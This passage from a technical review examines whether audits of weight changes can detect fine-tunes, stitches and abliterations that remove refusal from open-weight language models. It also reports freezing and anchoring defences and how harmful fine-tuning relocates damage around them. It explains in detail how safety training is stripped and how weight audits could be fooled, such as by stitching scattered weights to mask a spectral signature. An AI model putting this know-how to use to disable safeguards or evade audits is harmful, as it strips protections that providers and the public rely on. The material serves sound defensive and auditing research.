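Their numbers for Llama-2-7B are less symmetrical than this conclusion suggests. Harmful fine-tuning raised the average harmfulness of responses from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping the top half of the directions gave 2.61, or 52% of that increase, while keeping a random half gave 2.09, or 21%. For maths accuracy, the top half preserved about 60% of the improvement and the random half about 50%. In this model, the alignment directions seem to matter for both, but more for harm than for maths.

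Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different weight changes. Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite ways, so if there were a safety subspace, these two changes would be expected to overlap the most, but they didn't in any layer of any model. In the chat models, the strongest overlap was between the maths and the harmful fine-tunes. The researchers also fine-tuned models on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then tried to filter out the harm by removing the candidate directions from the change, but this lowered maths accuracy along with harmfulness. In the activations, two sets of harmful prompts didn't always have more in common with each other than with maths prompts.

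Ponkshe and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict the finding of Arditi and colleagues that a single direction controls refusal. A direction can control refusal in one model without being specific to safety, and it may no longer be the right direction after further training. An auditor needs a direction that is specific to safety and stays valid after training, because the candidate is by definition a model that somebody has changed. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments rule out only linear subspaces, so safety could still be separate in some more complicated way, but the audits proposed so far would have no simple way to measure that.

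### From a map to an audit

A SIL mask ranks the changes within one model and doesn't indicate whether the highest-ranked ones are harmful. Suppose a platform calculates the mask for every upload derived from Llama-3.1-8B, marks the top 20% of weights, and warns users that someone has altered these safety weights. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests would get a warning about 1.6 billion weights, and so would a model fine-tuned to write recipes, because the platform marks the same share of weights in every model.

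SIL also makes the audit circular. An unchanged weight has a SIL score of zero, so if at least 20% of the weights have changed and affect the loss, every marked weight will have changed, and an audit of the marked weights will always find that they were altered.

SNIP avoids this problem because it needs only one model. The auditor can calculate the mask from the signed reference before seeing any candidate, then measure what share of the total squared change falls on the marked weights. If the mask covers 3% of the model and an edit is spread evenly, the share will be about 3%. A share of 6% could come from an attack on refusal, but it could also come from a harmless medical fine-tune if the marked weights move more than average in any kind of training. To interpret the share, the auditor has to compare it with the shares for many benign edits of the same original.

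An audit needs to compare different fine-tunes using the same scoring examples. The harmless baseline of Poppi and colleagues doesn't provide this comparison because it kept the harmful fine-tune and changed the examples. The closest evidence comes from Ponkshe and colleagues, who compared maths training with harmful training and found that the two kinds of edit looked alike, but they studied directions instead of individual weights.

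An even harder case is a developer who trains a model to stop refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process. The safety layers that Li and colleagues describe affect this kind of mistaken refusal, so a legitimate attempt to fix it might well change the same weights as an attack. An audit tested only on maths and cooking models could have a much higher false positive rate on edits like this one.

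### Sufficient or necessary

A platform could avoid the question of what benign edits look like by instead using the map to clear models, treating refusal as intact whenever the marked weights are unchanged. This relies on the second premise, that removing refusal requires changing the marked weights. Stitching shows only that changing them is sufficient, since doing so broke safety while all the other weights kept their original values.

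Testing necessity would mean running the experiment in reverse, by restoring the original values of the marked weights in the unsafe model and leaving everything else as it is:

$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{reference}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{unsafe}}$$

If refusal came back, the marked weights would be necessary for the damage this fine-tune did, but a different fine-tune might still break refusal through other weights.

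There is already a good deal of evidence that refusal can be disabled at more than one place in a model. Weights chosen by Weight-Diff or SNIP also broke safety in the stitching experiment, although it took more of them. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report finding several neurons in each of seven models where altering any one of them while the model ran was enough to bypass refusal. Wei and colleagues and Poppi and colleagues both found that fine-tuning could remove refusal even when the weights they had located were frozen.

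Refusal seems to depend on several small parts of a model, and disabling any one of them is enough to break it, so someone trying to remove refusal doesn't have to target a particular part. Each time researchers find another such part, auditors have one more place to watch, and they still don't know how many are left.

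## Whether protecting the located weights preserves refusal

Researchers can test the second premise by freezing the weights they have located and training the rest. If nobody can remove refusal without changing the located weights, the model should keep refusing whatever its new training data contains. The argument for prevention depends on the same result.

### Freezing individual weights

Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama-2-7B-chat. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary, harmless instructions, which are enough to weaken its refusal. These are the shares of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse afterwards:

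| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Wei and colleagues consider the freeze effective only when the model is trained on ten examples and more than half of the weights are frozen. Even then, the model failed to refuse almost a quarter of the requests. After training on 100 examples, freezing two thirds of the weights lowered the failure rate by only five percentage points. The training data was harmless, so these failures occurred without any attempt to get around the freeze.

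Their explanation is that fine-tuning may create alternative pathways, through which the model learns to comply using weights outside the frozen set. Poppi and colleagues tested this explanation in the two models from their stitching experiment. They froze the safety weights that the languages share, repeated the harmful fine-tuning and used SIL to locate the weights that mattered this time. If the explanation is right, the new weights should be separate from the frozen ones, and stitching them into the original model should make it unsafe.

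Both predictions came true, but only the stitching result is evidence, because an unchanged weight always has a SIL score of zero and the first prediction could not have failed. In Qwen fine-tuned in English, stitching in the new weights gave a violation rate of 30.5% on English prompts, compared with 31.7% for the weights located without a freeze. On Bengali prompts the rates were 30.8% and 29.8%. The new weights gave a lower rate on Arabic prompts, at 17.5% compared with 23.8%, but overall fine-tuning with the freeze had weakened refusal through other weights about as effectively.

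After the freeze, the Qwen masks for the five languages shared 99.9% of their weights, up from 40.7–45.8%. Poppi and colleagues take this to mean that few weights with safety information were left. If so, a defender might be able to block the remaining ways of removing refusal by freezing a much larger part of the model.

### Finding the depth of the damage

Lee and colleagues tried protecting whole layers in six models from four families. They first removed each model's refusal by fine-tuning it on up to 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, then looked for the depth where the damage occurred.

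Their method, activation patching, runs the original and the damaged model side by side on the same text. At one chosen layer, the researchers replace the damaged model's activations with the original's, both for the prompt and for each new token of the reply. The damaged model's remaining layers then finish the computation with their altered weights. If the model refuses again, the changes in those upper layers aren't enough to stop it when they receive undamaged input. The researchers repeat this at different layers and record the share of harmful prompts refused, R(ℓ), after patching at layer ℓ. The recovery depth is the shallowest measured layer at which refusal reaches at least half of what patching the last layer achieves:

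$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : R(\ell) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} R(\text{last})\}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, refusal returned abruptly between layers 12 and 15. Patching at layer 12 restored it on at most 5% of the prompts, and patching at layer 15 restored it on 77–91%. The original model refused 92–96% of the prompts, so the recovery depth was 15. Because the measurements were three layers apart, the true depth could be 13 or 14.

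Lee and colleagues tested whether inserting activations from another model causes refusal regardless of what those activations represent. When they inserted the original model's activations from a harmless prompt, the refusal rate never rose above 10%. Activations from a different harmful prompt restored about half of the refusals when inserted in the middle layers. The method therefore seems to transfer information about the request, though some of that information isn't specific to it.

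### Freezing everything up to that depth

Lee and colleagues then returned to the original models, froze every layer up to the recovery depth, and repeated the harmful fine-tuning on the layers above. This is an adaptive evaluation, a test of a defence against someone who knows how it works, because the attacker trains the layers the defender has left unfrozen. In Llama they froze layers 0 to 17, or 18 of the 32. An earlier set of runs had put the recovery depth at 17, so this covered both estimates.

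Freezing more than half of the layers did not preserve refusal. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama refused 0% to 1% of harmful prompts, compared with 92% to 96% before. The other five models refused 0% to 3%, including one with 40 of its 48 layers frozen.

A freeze could also weaken an attack simply by leaving fewer weights to train. To separate this effect from the effect of position, each experiment had a matched control, which froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of the model. Refusal in the controls was at most 0.07. The table adds the share of responses that Llama-Guard rated unsafe:

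| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal, original | Refusal, frozen | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, frozen | Unsafe, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.89–0.92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 | 0.84–0.88 |
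| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.92–0.97 |

These experiments used LoRA. Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama test with full fine-tuning, which trains the unfrozen weights directly, and refusal again ended at 0.00 to 0.01.

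They also tested the safety layers that Li and colleagues had published for four chat models. Even with those layers frozen during the harmful fine-tuning, the models' refusal rates fell from at least 0.93 to between 0.00 and 0.19. None of the four did clearly better than a control with the same number of layers frozen elsewhere. Google's gemma-2b-it did best, with a refusal rate of 0.12 to 0.19, against 0.04 to 0.15 for its control.

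Li and colleagues reported that freezing these layers largely preserved refusal when they fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and on data containing a backdoor. Lee and colleagues instead fine-tuned on harmful requests with compliant answers. Both results can be right, since a freeze that prevents accidental damage may fail when fine-tuning directly trains the model to comply.

### Where the damage moves

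Patching the Llama models again showed how the fine-tuning had got around the freeze. Lee and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of frozen layers, three of each, and measured the recovery depth in all of them:

| Frozen layers | Recovery depth in the three versions |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0 to 23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
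| 0 to 27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Some of this shift is automatic. Frozen layers compute the same activations as in the original model, so patching there changes nothing and the recovery depth must lie higher up. But with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the recovery depth could have been as low as 18, and it was 27 or 28. Patching in the other direction gave a consistent result. Inserting activations from layer 28 of the damaged model into the original eliminated its refusals, while activations from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left refusal at 78–85%.

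Fine-tuning without a freeze also changed the upper layers, but the model still refused once those layers received undamaged input. After the freeze, changes in the same layers were enough to remove refusal. The recovery depth therefore shows where one fine-tune did its damage, and a different fine-tune can do damage elsewhere. The freeze also increased the average change per trainable matrix to as much as 1.57 times its size without a freeze, although the total change was smaller.

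Llama is the most extreme case. The recovery depth was only two layers above the frozen part in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, and two to nine layers above it in the other three models. For OLMo-2-7B and Yi, the frozen part didn't cover the original recovery depth in every run, so those two models provide weaker evidence about relocation. All the attacks used the same kind of training and the same source of harmful examples. The loss of refusal despite the freeze is much better established than any general rule about where the damage occurs.

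Lee and colleagues also tested how much of a model they had to freeze for refusal to survive. Even with only the last one or two layers trainable, four of the six models ended up refusing at most 13% of harmful prompts. The two OLMo models kept more of their refusal. With one trainable layer, OLMo-2-13B still refused 90–96%, and Llama-Guard rated none of its responses unsafe. The defence worked in that case, but a customer who can train only one of 40 layers probably can't adapt the model very much.

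Freezing a middle band of layers, as Li and colleagues proposed, also leaves the bottom layers trainable. Training only the bottom four layers removed most of the refusal in all six models, and Llama-Guard rated at least half of their responses unsafe.

### When freezing helps

Freezing did much better against small amounts of harmful data. Without freezing, five harmful examples reduced Llama's refusal to between 0.00 and 0.05. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, it stayed between 0.91 and 0.96, almost the same as in the original model. The matched control reached only 0.16 to 0.24, so the position of the frozen layers mattered here. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25.

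A freeze withstands more harmful examples in some models than in others. After 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B still refused 95–98% of the time, while Tulu refused 21–52% and Qwen 33–60%. In Yi, the freeze and the matched control both worked at ten examples, so there was no sign that the location mattered. Five or ten examples didn't remove refusal from OLMo-2-13B even without a freeze, so those runs couldn't show whether the freeze helped.

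A provider is more likely to see a legitimate dataset with a few harmful examples in it. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 100 training examples for Llama and varied the harmful share:

| Harmful share | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, frozen | Refusal, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.02–0.06 |
| 15% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 |
| 35% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00–0.02 |

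At 5%, Llama-Guard's unsafe rate also fell from 0.78–0.94 to 0.08–0.16. The frozen model learned the customer's task only slightly less well than the unfrozen one, so freezing is a practical precaution against accidents. However, someone who wants to remove refusal can overcome it by adding more harmful examples.

The 5% figure may not apply to larger datasets. Five percent of 100 examples is only five examples, and freezing also preserved refusal against five examples when all the data was harmful. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, a customer with 10,000 examples could break refusal even if well under 1% of them were harmful. Freezing would probably work best if the provider filtered the training data first, leaving only the few harmful examples the filter missed.

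### Why the two measures disagree

Freezing the located weights completely failed to preserve refusal after 100 harmful examples. However, Llama-Guard classified fewer responses as unsafe with the freeze than without it in all six models. The matched controls showed little of this improvement.

The refusal measure counts a response as a refusal if its first 400 characters contain a fixed phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". It misses responses that Llama-Guard rates as safe but that contain none of those phrases. Lee and colleagues counted 535 of these among 1,800 responses from the frozen models, or 30%, compared with 7% without the freeze. Only one of the 535 was garbled, so the models hadn't simply broken down. Two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked to write a program that steals company data, the frozen Llama gave no help. It repeated the request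 as the start of a sentence and ended the sentence by calling this illegal and unethical.

The frozen models are less dangerous than their refusal rate of 0.00 to 0.03 suggests. The difference between refusing and responding safely was greatest in Qwen with a single trainable layer, which refused only 7–10% of harmful prompts but gave unsafe responses to at most 3%. With the main freeze, however, nearly all of the models still gave mostly unsafe responses, and about nine in ten of Llama's were unsafe. Partial protection against harmful answers is useful to a provider, but an auditor couldn't describe the safety behaviour of any of these models as intact.

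### An intact region doesn't clear a model

Layers 0 to 17 of the frozen Llama are bit-identical to the original's. If a platform marked these layers as the safety region and cleared every upload in which they were unchanged, it would clear this model, which refuses almost nothing.

Fine-tuning removed refusal while the located region stayed frozen, whether researchers had found that region with SNIP, SIL, activation comparisons or patching. This refutes the second premise, that protecting the located weights preserves refusal, for the maps proposed so far.

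The auditor could enlarge the region to cover the whole model. The premise would then be true, since nobody can change a model's behaviour on the same prompts without changing some weight, but the check would just be a hash comparison, which every benign edit also fails. The OLMo results suggest that a slightly smaller region might be enough for some models, but checking it would still flag almost every fine-tune.

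Harmless fine-tuning can change the same weights, so a localization audit can at most suggest where to look first. The auditor has to examine changes to all of the model's weights or test its behaviour before clearing it.

### Other ways to protect refusal

Several newer defences try to protect refusal without relying on a map of safety weights, but each needs the defender to control something that an ordinary open-weight release gives away.

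In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue that constraints inside a model fail because it has so many weights that training can nearly always reach the same behaviour another way. They trained models on harmful examples while limiting how far the weights could move in total. Between training steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%, although the weights' distance from their original values stayed almost constant. Harmless training moved the weights more than twice as far. In another test, they restricted the change in each weight matrix to rank 1 and made it respond to only one random direction of the input. Harmful behaviour came back in every trial.

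They therefore constrain the model's output end. The final hidden state is the list of numbers that the last layer passes to the step that chooses the next token, so any change in behaviour has to go through it. The provider records this state in the original model for a few harmful prompts, called anchors, and penalizes the model for moving away from it during fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h(x_i) - h_{\text{original}}(x_i) \rVert^2$$

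Here h(xᵢ) is the final hidden state at the end of anchor prompt xᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 10% harmful training data, the share of harmful responses averaged 5.7% over four tasks, compared with 70.7% without a defence, and the models learned the tasks about equally well. A single anchor prompt was enough to reduce the share to about 6%.

The same penalty worked badly at every layer tested before the final one. The share of harmful responses was 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2 and 55.9% at layer 30, compared with 5.8% at the final layer. This supports the relocation result of Lee and colleagues with a different method, since the layers after the penalty could apparently compensate for it.

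The defence only works if the provider runs the fine-tuning, because anyone training the model on their own computer can leave the penalty out. In the study's threat model, the attacker supplies harmful data for otherwise ordinary training. An attack designed around the anchors would be stronger.

For models that people download, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, propose leaving most weights open and protecting one small component after the last layer. The component lets text generation proceed as normal but can stop the model from learning from an example. It calculates

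$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where h is the example's activations and W is a fixed matrix that keeps only the directions that known harmful examples don't use. Harmful examples therefore have a ratio close to zero. If the ratio is below a threshold, the component sets the gradient to zero, and the layers before it learn nothing from that example.

In six combinations of model and dataset, harmful fine-tuning did not change the protected models' attack success rate. For Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, the rate stayed at 0.01, while an unprotected copy's rose to 0.74. On the hardest dataset, however, the threshold also blocked 21% of harmless examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama.

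The unchanged success rates are less impressive than they look, because the attacker's data overlapped with the data used to build the component. On two of the three datasets, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that Huang and colleagues had used to build it, and on the third their reference data also covered the attacker's. If the component blocks every training example, the model can't learn from them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful data unlike their reference set can get through and gradually undo the protection. They also exclude attackers who delete or bypass the component, although anyone who downloads the model in the ordinary way has the component too. They suggest merging it with neighbouring computations to make removal harder, but discuss this mainly in theory.

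Tamper-resistant training aims to make all the released weights hard to repurpose, usually by simulating attacks during training. It has worked poorly so far. In tests by Huang and colleagues, one method, RepNoise, damaged the model's text so badly in three of six settings that they didn't report the attack's success rate there. Another, Booster, cut the success rate for Qwen on one benchmark from 0.55 to 0.16, but the rate for Llama with Booster was 0.62. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) reviews the field and reports that later attacks broke two other methods, TAR and SEAM, and that existing defences tend to weaken when the attack varies.

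Russinovich, of Microsoft, instead assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal and tries to make the resulting model useless. During training, the developer simulates abliteration and teaches the model to give fluent but wrong answers to dangerous questions when abliterated, while other training objectives preserve its normal behaviour. In a harmless demonstration that replaced the wrong answers with a marker phrase, the model produced the phrase in 0.55% of responses before abliteration and 99.98% after.

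Seven of the eight models in the main experiment met the study's criteria. After abliteration, 51–90% of their answers to dangerous requests contained a fatal flaw, according to an AI judge, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after the same attack. The attacker can't tell from a single answer whether it is flawed, but comparing many answers to the same question can help. With 64 answers per question, this recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts in Qwen3-14B, and considerably more in some other models.

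The defence also assumes that the attacker has no independent source of correct information, and it can't protect a model if a clean version is already public. A faulty chemical procedure may be dangerous too, and Russinovich leaves open how a developer could ensure that the wrong answers are safe.

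## What the weight difference reveals about an edit

Fine-tuning can remove refusal through many different weights, so an auditor can't rely on checking a short list of places. An auditor with an attested reference can instead compare the whole model against it by calculating ΔW for every matrix. This helps only if the auditor can tell a harmful change from a benign edit, which is the third premise of the argument for weight audits.

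The weight difference shows how many weights changed, which layers they are in, how large the change is and how many directions it spans. Size alone doesn't help much in identifying harmful edits. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 pairs of models from before and after ordinary training, mostly for maths and other reasoning tasks. The changes ranged from 0.04% to 12% of the size of the original weights. This 300-fold range among harmless edits leaves little room for a threshold that only harmful edits would exceed.

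### Calculating E1

E1 is the share of a change that lies in its largest singular direction. Take one difference with the singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, and another with 5, 5, 5 and 5:

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = \frac{100}{103} \approx 0.97 \qquad \frac{5^2}{5^2 + 5^2 + 5^2 + 5^2} = \frac{25}{100} = 0.25$$

The two changes are almost equally large, but the first lies almost entirely in one direction, while the second is spread equally across four. E1 is at least 1 divided by the rank, so its minimum is 0.25 for a rank-4 change and about 0.06 for a rank-16 LoRA fine-tune. Abliterating a single direction gives an E1 of 1.

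Hurtado averages E1 over two matrices in each layer of the middle third of the model, the ones through which the attention and feed-forward parts write to the residual stream. This average can hide an edit confined to a few matrices. If someone changed one of ten matrices along a single direction, and the nine unchanged matrices counted as zero, the average would be only 0.1. An auditor should also look at the values for individual matrices.

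### Few weights, many directions

These four differences, each with four rows and four columns, combine few or many changed weights with one or four directions:

| Difference | Entries changed | E1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry is 1 | 16 of 16 | 1 |
| One row of ones, zeros elsewhere | 4 of 16 | 1 |
| Ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 4 of 16 | 0.25 |
| Every entry is 1 or −1, with all rows perpendicular | 16 of 16 | 0.25 |

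When every entry is 1, all four rows are the same, so the output always points along (1, 1, 1, 1). The only nonzero singular value is 4, so E1 is 16/16 = 1. When only the diagonal entries are 1 and the rest are 0, all four singular values are 1, so E1 is 1/4.

This matters for stitching, which keeps some entries of a difference and sets the others to zero. If the unsafe version differs from the reference by the matrix of ones, and someone copies only the diagonal weights, E1 drops from 1 to 0.25. An auditor who looked only at E1 would see a change in many directions and might take it for ordinary fine-tuning. Counting entries would show that 12 of the 16 weights exactly match the reference. But copying all of one neuron's incoming weights changes only one row, which leaves E1 at 1. An auditor of stitched models therefore needs both the count of unchanged weights and the spectrum (the full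 list of singular values).

No one knows how well either measure works on real stitched models. Hurtado's evaluation covers abliterated models, fine-tunes and merges, but no stitched models. Poppi and colleagues made stitched models and tested their behaviour, but not whether a weight audit could detect them. Running both measures on models like theirs would be fairly simple.

### Ordinary training can also change few weights

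A count of changed weights would be most useful if benign training always changed nearly every weight. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, comes close. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of weights unchanged.

Reinforcement learning is very different. The model typically writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Mukherjee and colleagues examined ten published models that had gone through reinforcement learning or preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Training had left between 68.5% and 96.0% of their weights unchanged. The figure was 81.4% for the preference tuning of Tulu-3-8B, one of the ten models, which Lee and colleagues also used in their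 freezing experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues report the rank of the changes for four of the models, and it was nearly full, at 99.2–99.8% of the maximum.

Full rank doesn't determine E1, because all but one of the directions could be weak. Yu and colleagues also report the stable rank, which is 1 divided by E1, and the last column below shows their medians converted to E1. Their study is mainly about on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own text and a teacher model gives feedback on every token.

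| Training | Pairs of models | Weights unchanged | Median E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning or distillation on fixed text | 3 | 3–29% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 35–88% | 0.06–0.08 |
| On-policy distillation | 7 | 64–83% | 0.05–0.14 |

These benign edits mostly change a minority of the weights, in many directions. An auditor would expect the same from a stitch that copies weights scattered over a matrix. Combining the count with E1 would distinguish such a stitch from an abliteration or a supervised fine-tune, but probably not from a model trained with reinforcement learning to solve maths problems.

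An auditor can't reliably identify a harmful edit by which layers it changed, either. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes mostly the middle layers, where Li and colleagues located their safety layers. Mukherjee and colleagues, however, found the changes spread fairly evenly over all layers, and so did Yu and colleagues. An auditor who treated changes in the middle layers as suspicious would therefore flag at least some harmless reinforcement learning.

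### Why the count depends on the file format

Auditors also have to decide what counts as a change. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which larger numbers are spaced further apart. The gap between neighbouring numbers is about 0.0001 near 0.02 and about 0.000008 near 0.001. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so a weight near 0.001 could move to the next possible value and still count as unchanged.

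Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test that adjusts to these gaps and counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is exactly the same. They found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The choice of test can make a big difference for a single model. With this test, 54% of the weights in DeepScaleR, a small maths model, were unchanged, but Yu and colleagues, who used the fixed tolerance, got 78% for what appears to be the same pair of models.

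Rounding is much of the reason so many weights stay the same. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that bfloat16 rounds away any update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight, and most updates in reinforcement learning are smaller than that. When researchers trained models entirely in 32-bit numbers, few weights stayed the same.

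Researchers disagree somewhat about what else causes this. Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause is that the training text resembles what the model would already write, so the model needs little correction. Zhu and colleagues argue that updates tend to concentrate in places particular to each model, and that rounding hides the small updates elsewhere. They compared five models trained from the same original with different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights had an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.55–0.60, compared with 0.37–0.47 for random sets of the same size.

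If Zhu and colleagues are right, an auditor could learn where benign training usually changes a given original, and look more closely at candidates that were changed elsewhere. Full-precision (32-bit) files might also help the auditor distinguish training from stitching. They would show the tiny training updates that bfloat16 rounds away, whereas stitching leaves the uncopied weights exactly equal to the reference in any format. Both ideas still need testing, and the second requires an uploader who has the 32-bit weights and is willing to provide them.

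### A high E1 shows an edit, not a removal

A low E1 can't clear a model, and a high one can't convict it. Hurtado demonstrated this with two controls.

The first control removed a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction. E1 was 1.0, the highest possible value, but the model still refused, and an automated judge rated none of its responses unsafe. When Hurtado removed the refusal direction itself, the judge rated 75% of the model's responses unsafe. E1 can't distinguish these two edits because it measures how concentrated a change is, not its direction.

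In the second control, Hurtado took an already abliterated model and applied a known method for strengthening refusal. The refusal rate rose from 0.12 to 1.0, and E1 was again 1.0. So an edit that makes a model refuse more can have the same E1 as one that makes it refuse less. This result is a little harder to interpret than the first, because Hurtado doesn't specify which model was the reference. If it was the model before abliteration, ΔW also included the abliteration, which would produce a high E1 on its own.

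Platforms may well receive strengthened models, since abliteration is popular and developers want to defend against it. Hurtado's set of benign edits includes no strengthened models, and Hurtado acknowledges that this makes the study's false positive rate optimistic.

Low-rank fine-tuning raises the same problem. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Schulman that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. A rank-1 fine-tune has an E1 of exactly 1 in every matrix it changes, whatever the model learns.

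A single direction can also have a large effect when E1 is low. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers kept only the strongest direction of each weight change from reinforcement learning and scaled it up to the size of the full change. The resulting model reasoned almost as well as the fully trained one. Yu and colleagues found something similar for on-policy distillation with the top 1% of directions, though the same procedure failed for supervised fine-tuning. Abliteration is therefore not the only kind of change in which one direction can have a strong effect.

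### Checking which way the edit points

Checking whether the main direction of ΔW aligns with the refusal direction would exclude Hurtado's first control but not the second, because strengthening refusal also changes the model along that direction. Hurtado added such a check to E1 and found that it didn't make the audit more specific.

Another measure compares how strongly the two models write along a direction v, such as the refusal direction:

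$$\delta(v) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\langle v^\top W_{\text{candidate}},\; v^\top W_{\text{reference}} \rangle}{\lVert v^\top W_{\text{reference}} \rVert^2}\right)$$

The row vᵀW describes what the matrix W writes along v for each input, and the angle brackets multiply two such rows entry by entry and add up the results. If the candidate's row is the same as the reference's, the fraction is 1 and δ is 0. If the candidate writes half as strongly, δ is 0.5, and if it writes nothing along v, δ is 1. If it writes more strongly than the reference, the maximum sets δ to 0 instead of a negative number.

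Unlike E1, δ responds only when something is missing, so in principle it could separate removal from strengthening. Hurtado took the highest δ over several refusal-related directions and all the examined matrices. This version was less accurate on unfamiliar model families than Hurtado's main audit. Hurtado doesn't report its value for the strengthened model, which would have been the most interesting test.

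### Twenty-three versions of one model

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, a community report, provides evidence from models that people really download. It compares 23 modified versions of a small Google model with the original, tensor by tensor, and tests each one on 400 harmful requests. A tensor here is a whole matrix or list of weights, so changing one can alter millions of weights. The edits affected between 21 and 381 tensors, out of 719 in most of the files and 665 in the others. The report sometimes calls these "21 weights" or "381 weights", which makes the edits sound far smaller than they are.

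The number of changed tensors was a poor guide to refusal:

| Versions | Tensors changed | Requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 30.8% |
| Smallest abliteration | 21 | 93.8% |
| Edit against hedging on controversial topics | 40 | 33.5% |
| Edit to the feed-forward parts only | 152 | 85.8% |
| Four fine-tunes | 294 | 34.5%, 40.0%, 94.8% and 95.5% |
| Two of the largest edits | 381 | 30.8% and 72.0% |

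The original model's rate is high because it complied with all 100 requests about copyrighted text. It complied with about 8% of the other 300.

The four fine-tunes changed exactly the same tensors, but two refused nearly as often as the original and two hardly refused at all. At least one of the two that hardly refused started from an abliterated model. The edit against hedging is a real-world counterpart to Hurtado's first control. Its maker applied the same general technique as abliteration to the same two kinds of matrix as in nine of the abliterated versions, but targeted hedging instead of refusal, and refusal barely changed.

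The two edits to 381 tensors differed mainly in size, and the one that reduced refusal was on average 7.5 times as large. Abliterlitics concludes that the size of an edit matters more than how much of the model it affects, but these two edits aren't strong evidence for that. The larger edit also damaged the model badly, lowering its score on a maths test by 21 percentage points and causing some empty or unfinished responses. Most of its 381 tensors had hardly changed, while a few had changed enormously, so the count of changed tensors is somewhat misleading.

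The evidence is also limited because the report covers only one original model and a language model judged all the responses. Two versions with identical weights received compliance rates of 98.5% and 99.3%, so differences of about a percentage point are not meaningful. The contrasts in the table are much larger, and they agree with Hurtado's controls.

### Undoing the strongest part of the change

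An auditor can also use ΔW to run an experiment. If the strongest directions of the change are responsible for the loss of refusal, subtracting them from the candidate should bring refusal back. Lee and colleagues tried this by removing the top two directions from each matrix that fine-tuning had changed:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{candidate}} - \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top - \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top$$

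Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values of ΔW, and each pair u, v gives the corresponding output and input directions. The repair requires only the candidate and a trusted reference, not knowledge of the training data.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples removed refusal from four models, Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Subtracting the top two directions of the weight difference restored refusal to between 0.76 and 1.00. Subtracting two random directions never raised it above 0.26, but this comparison is not entirely fair because the random directions contained less of the difference.

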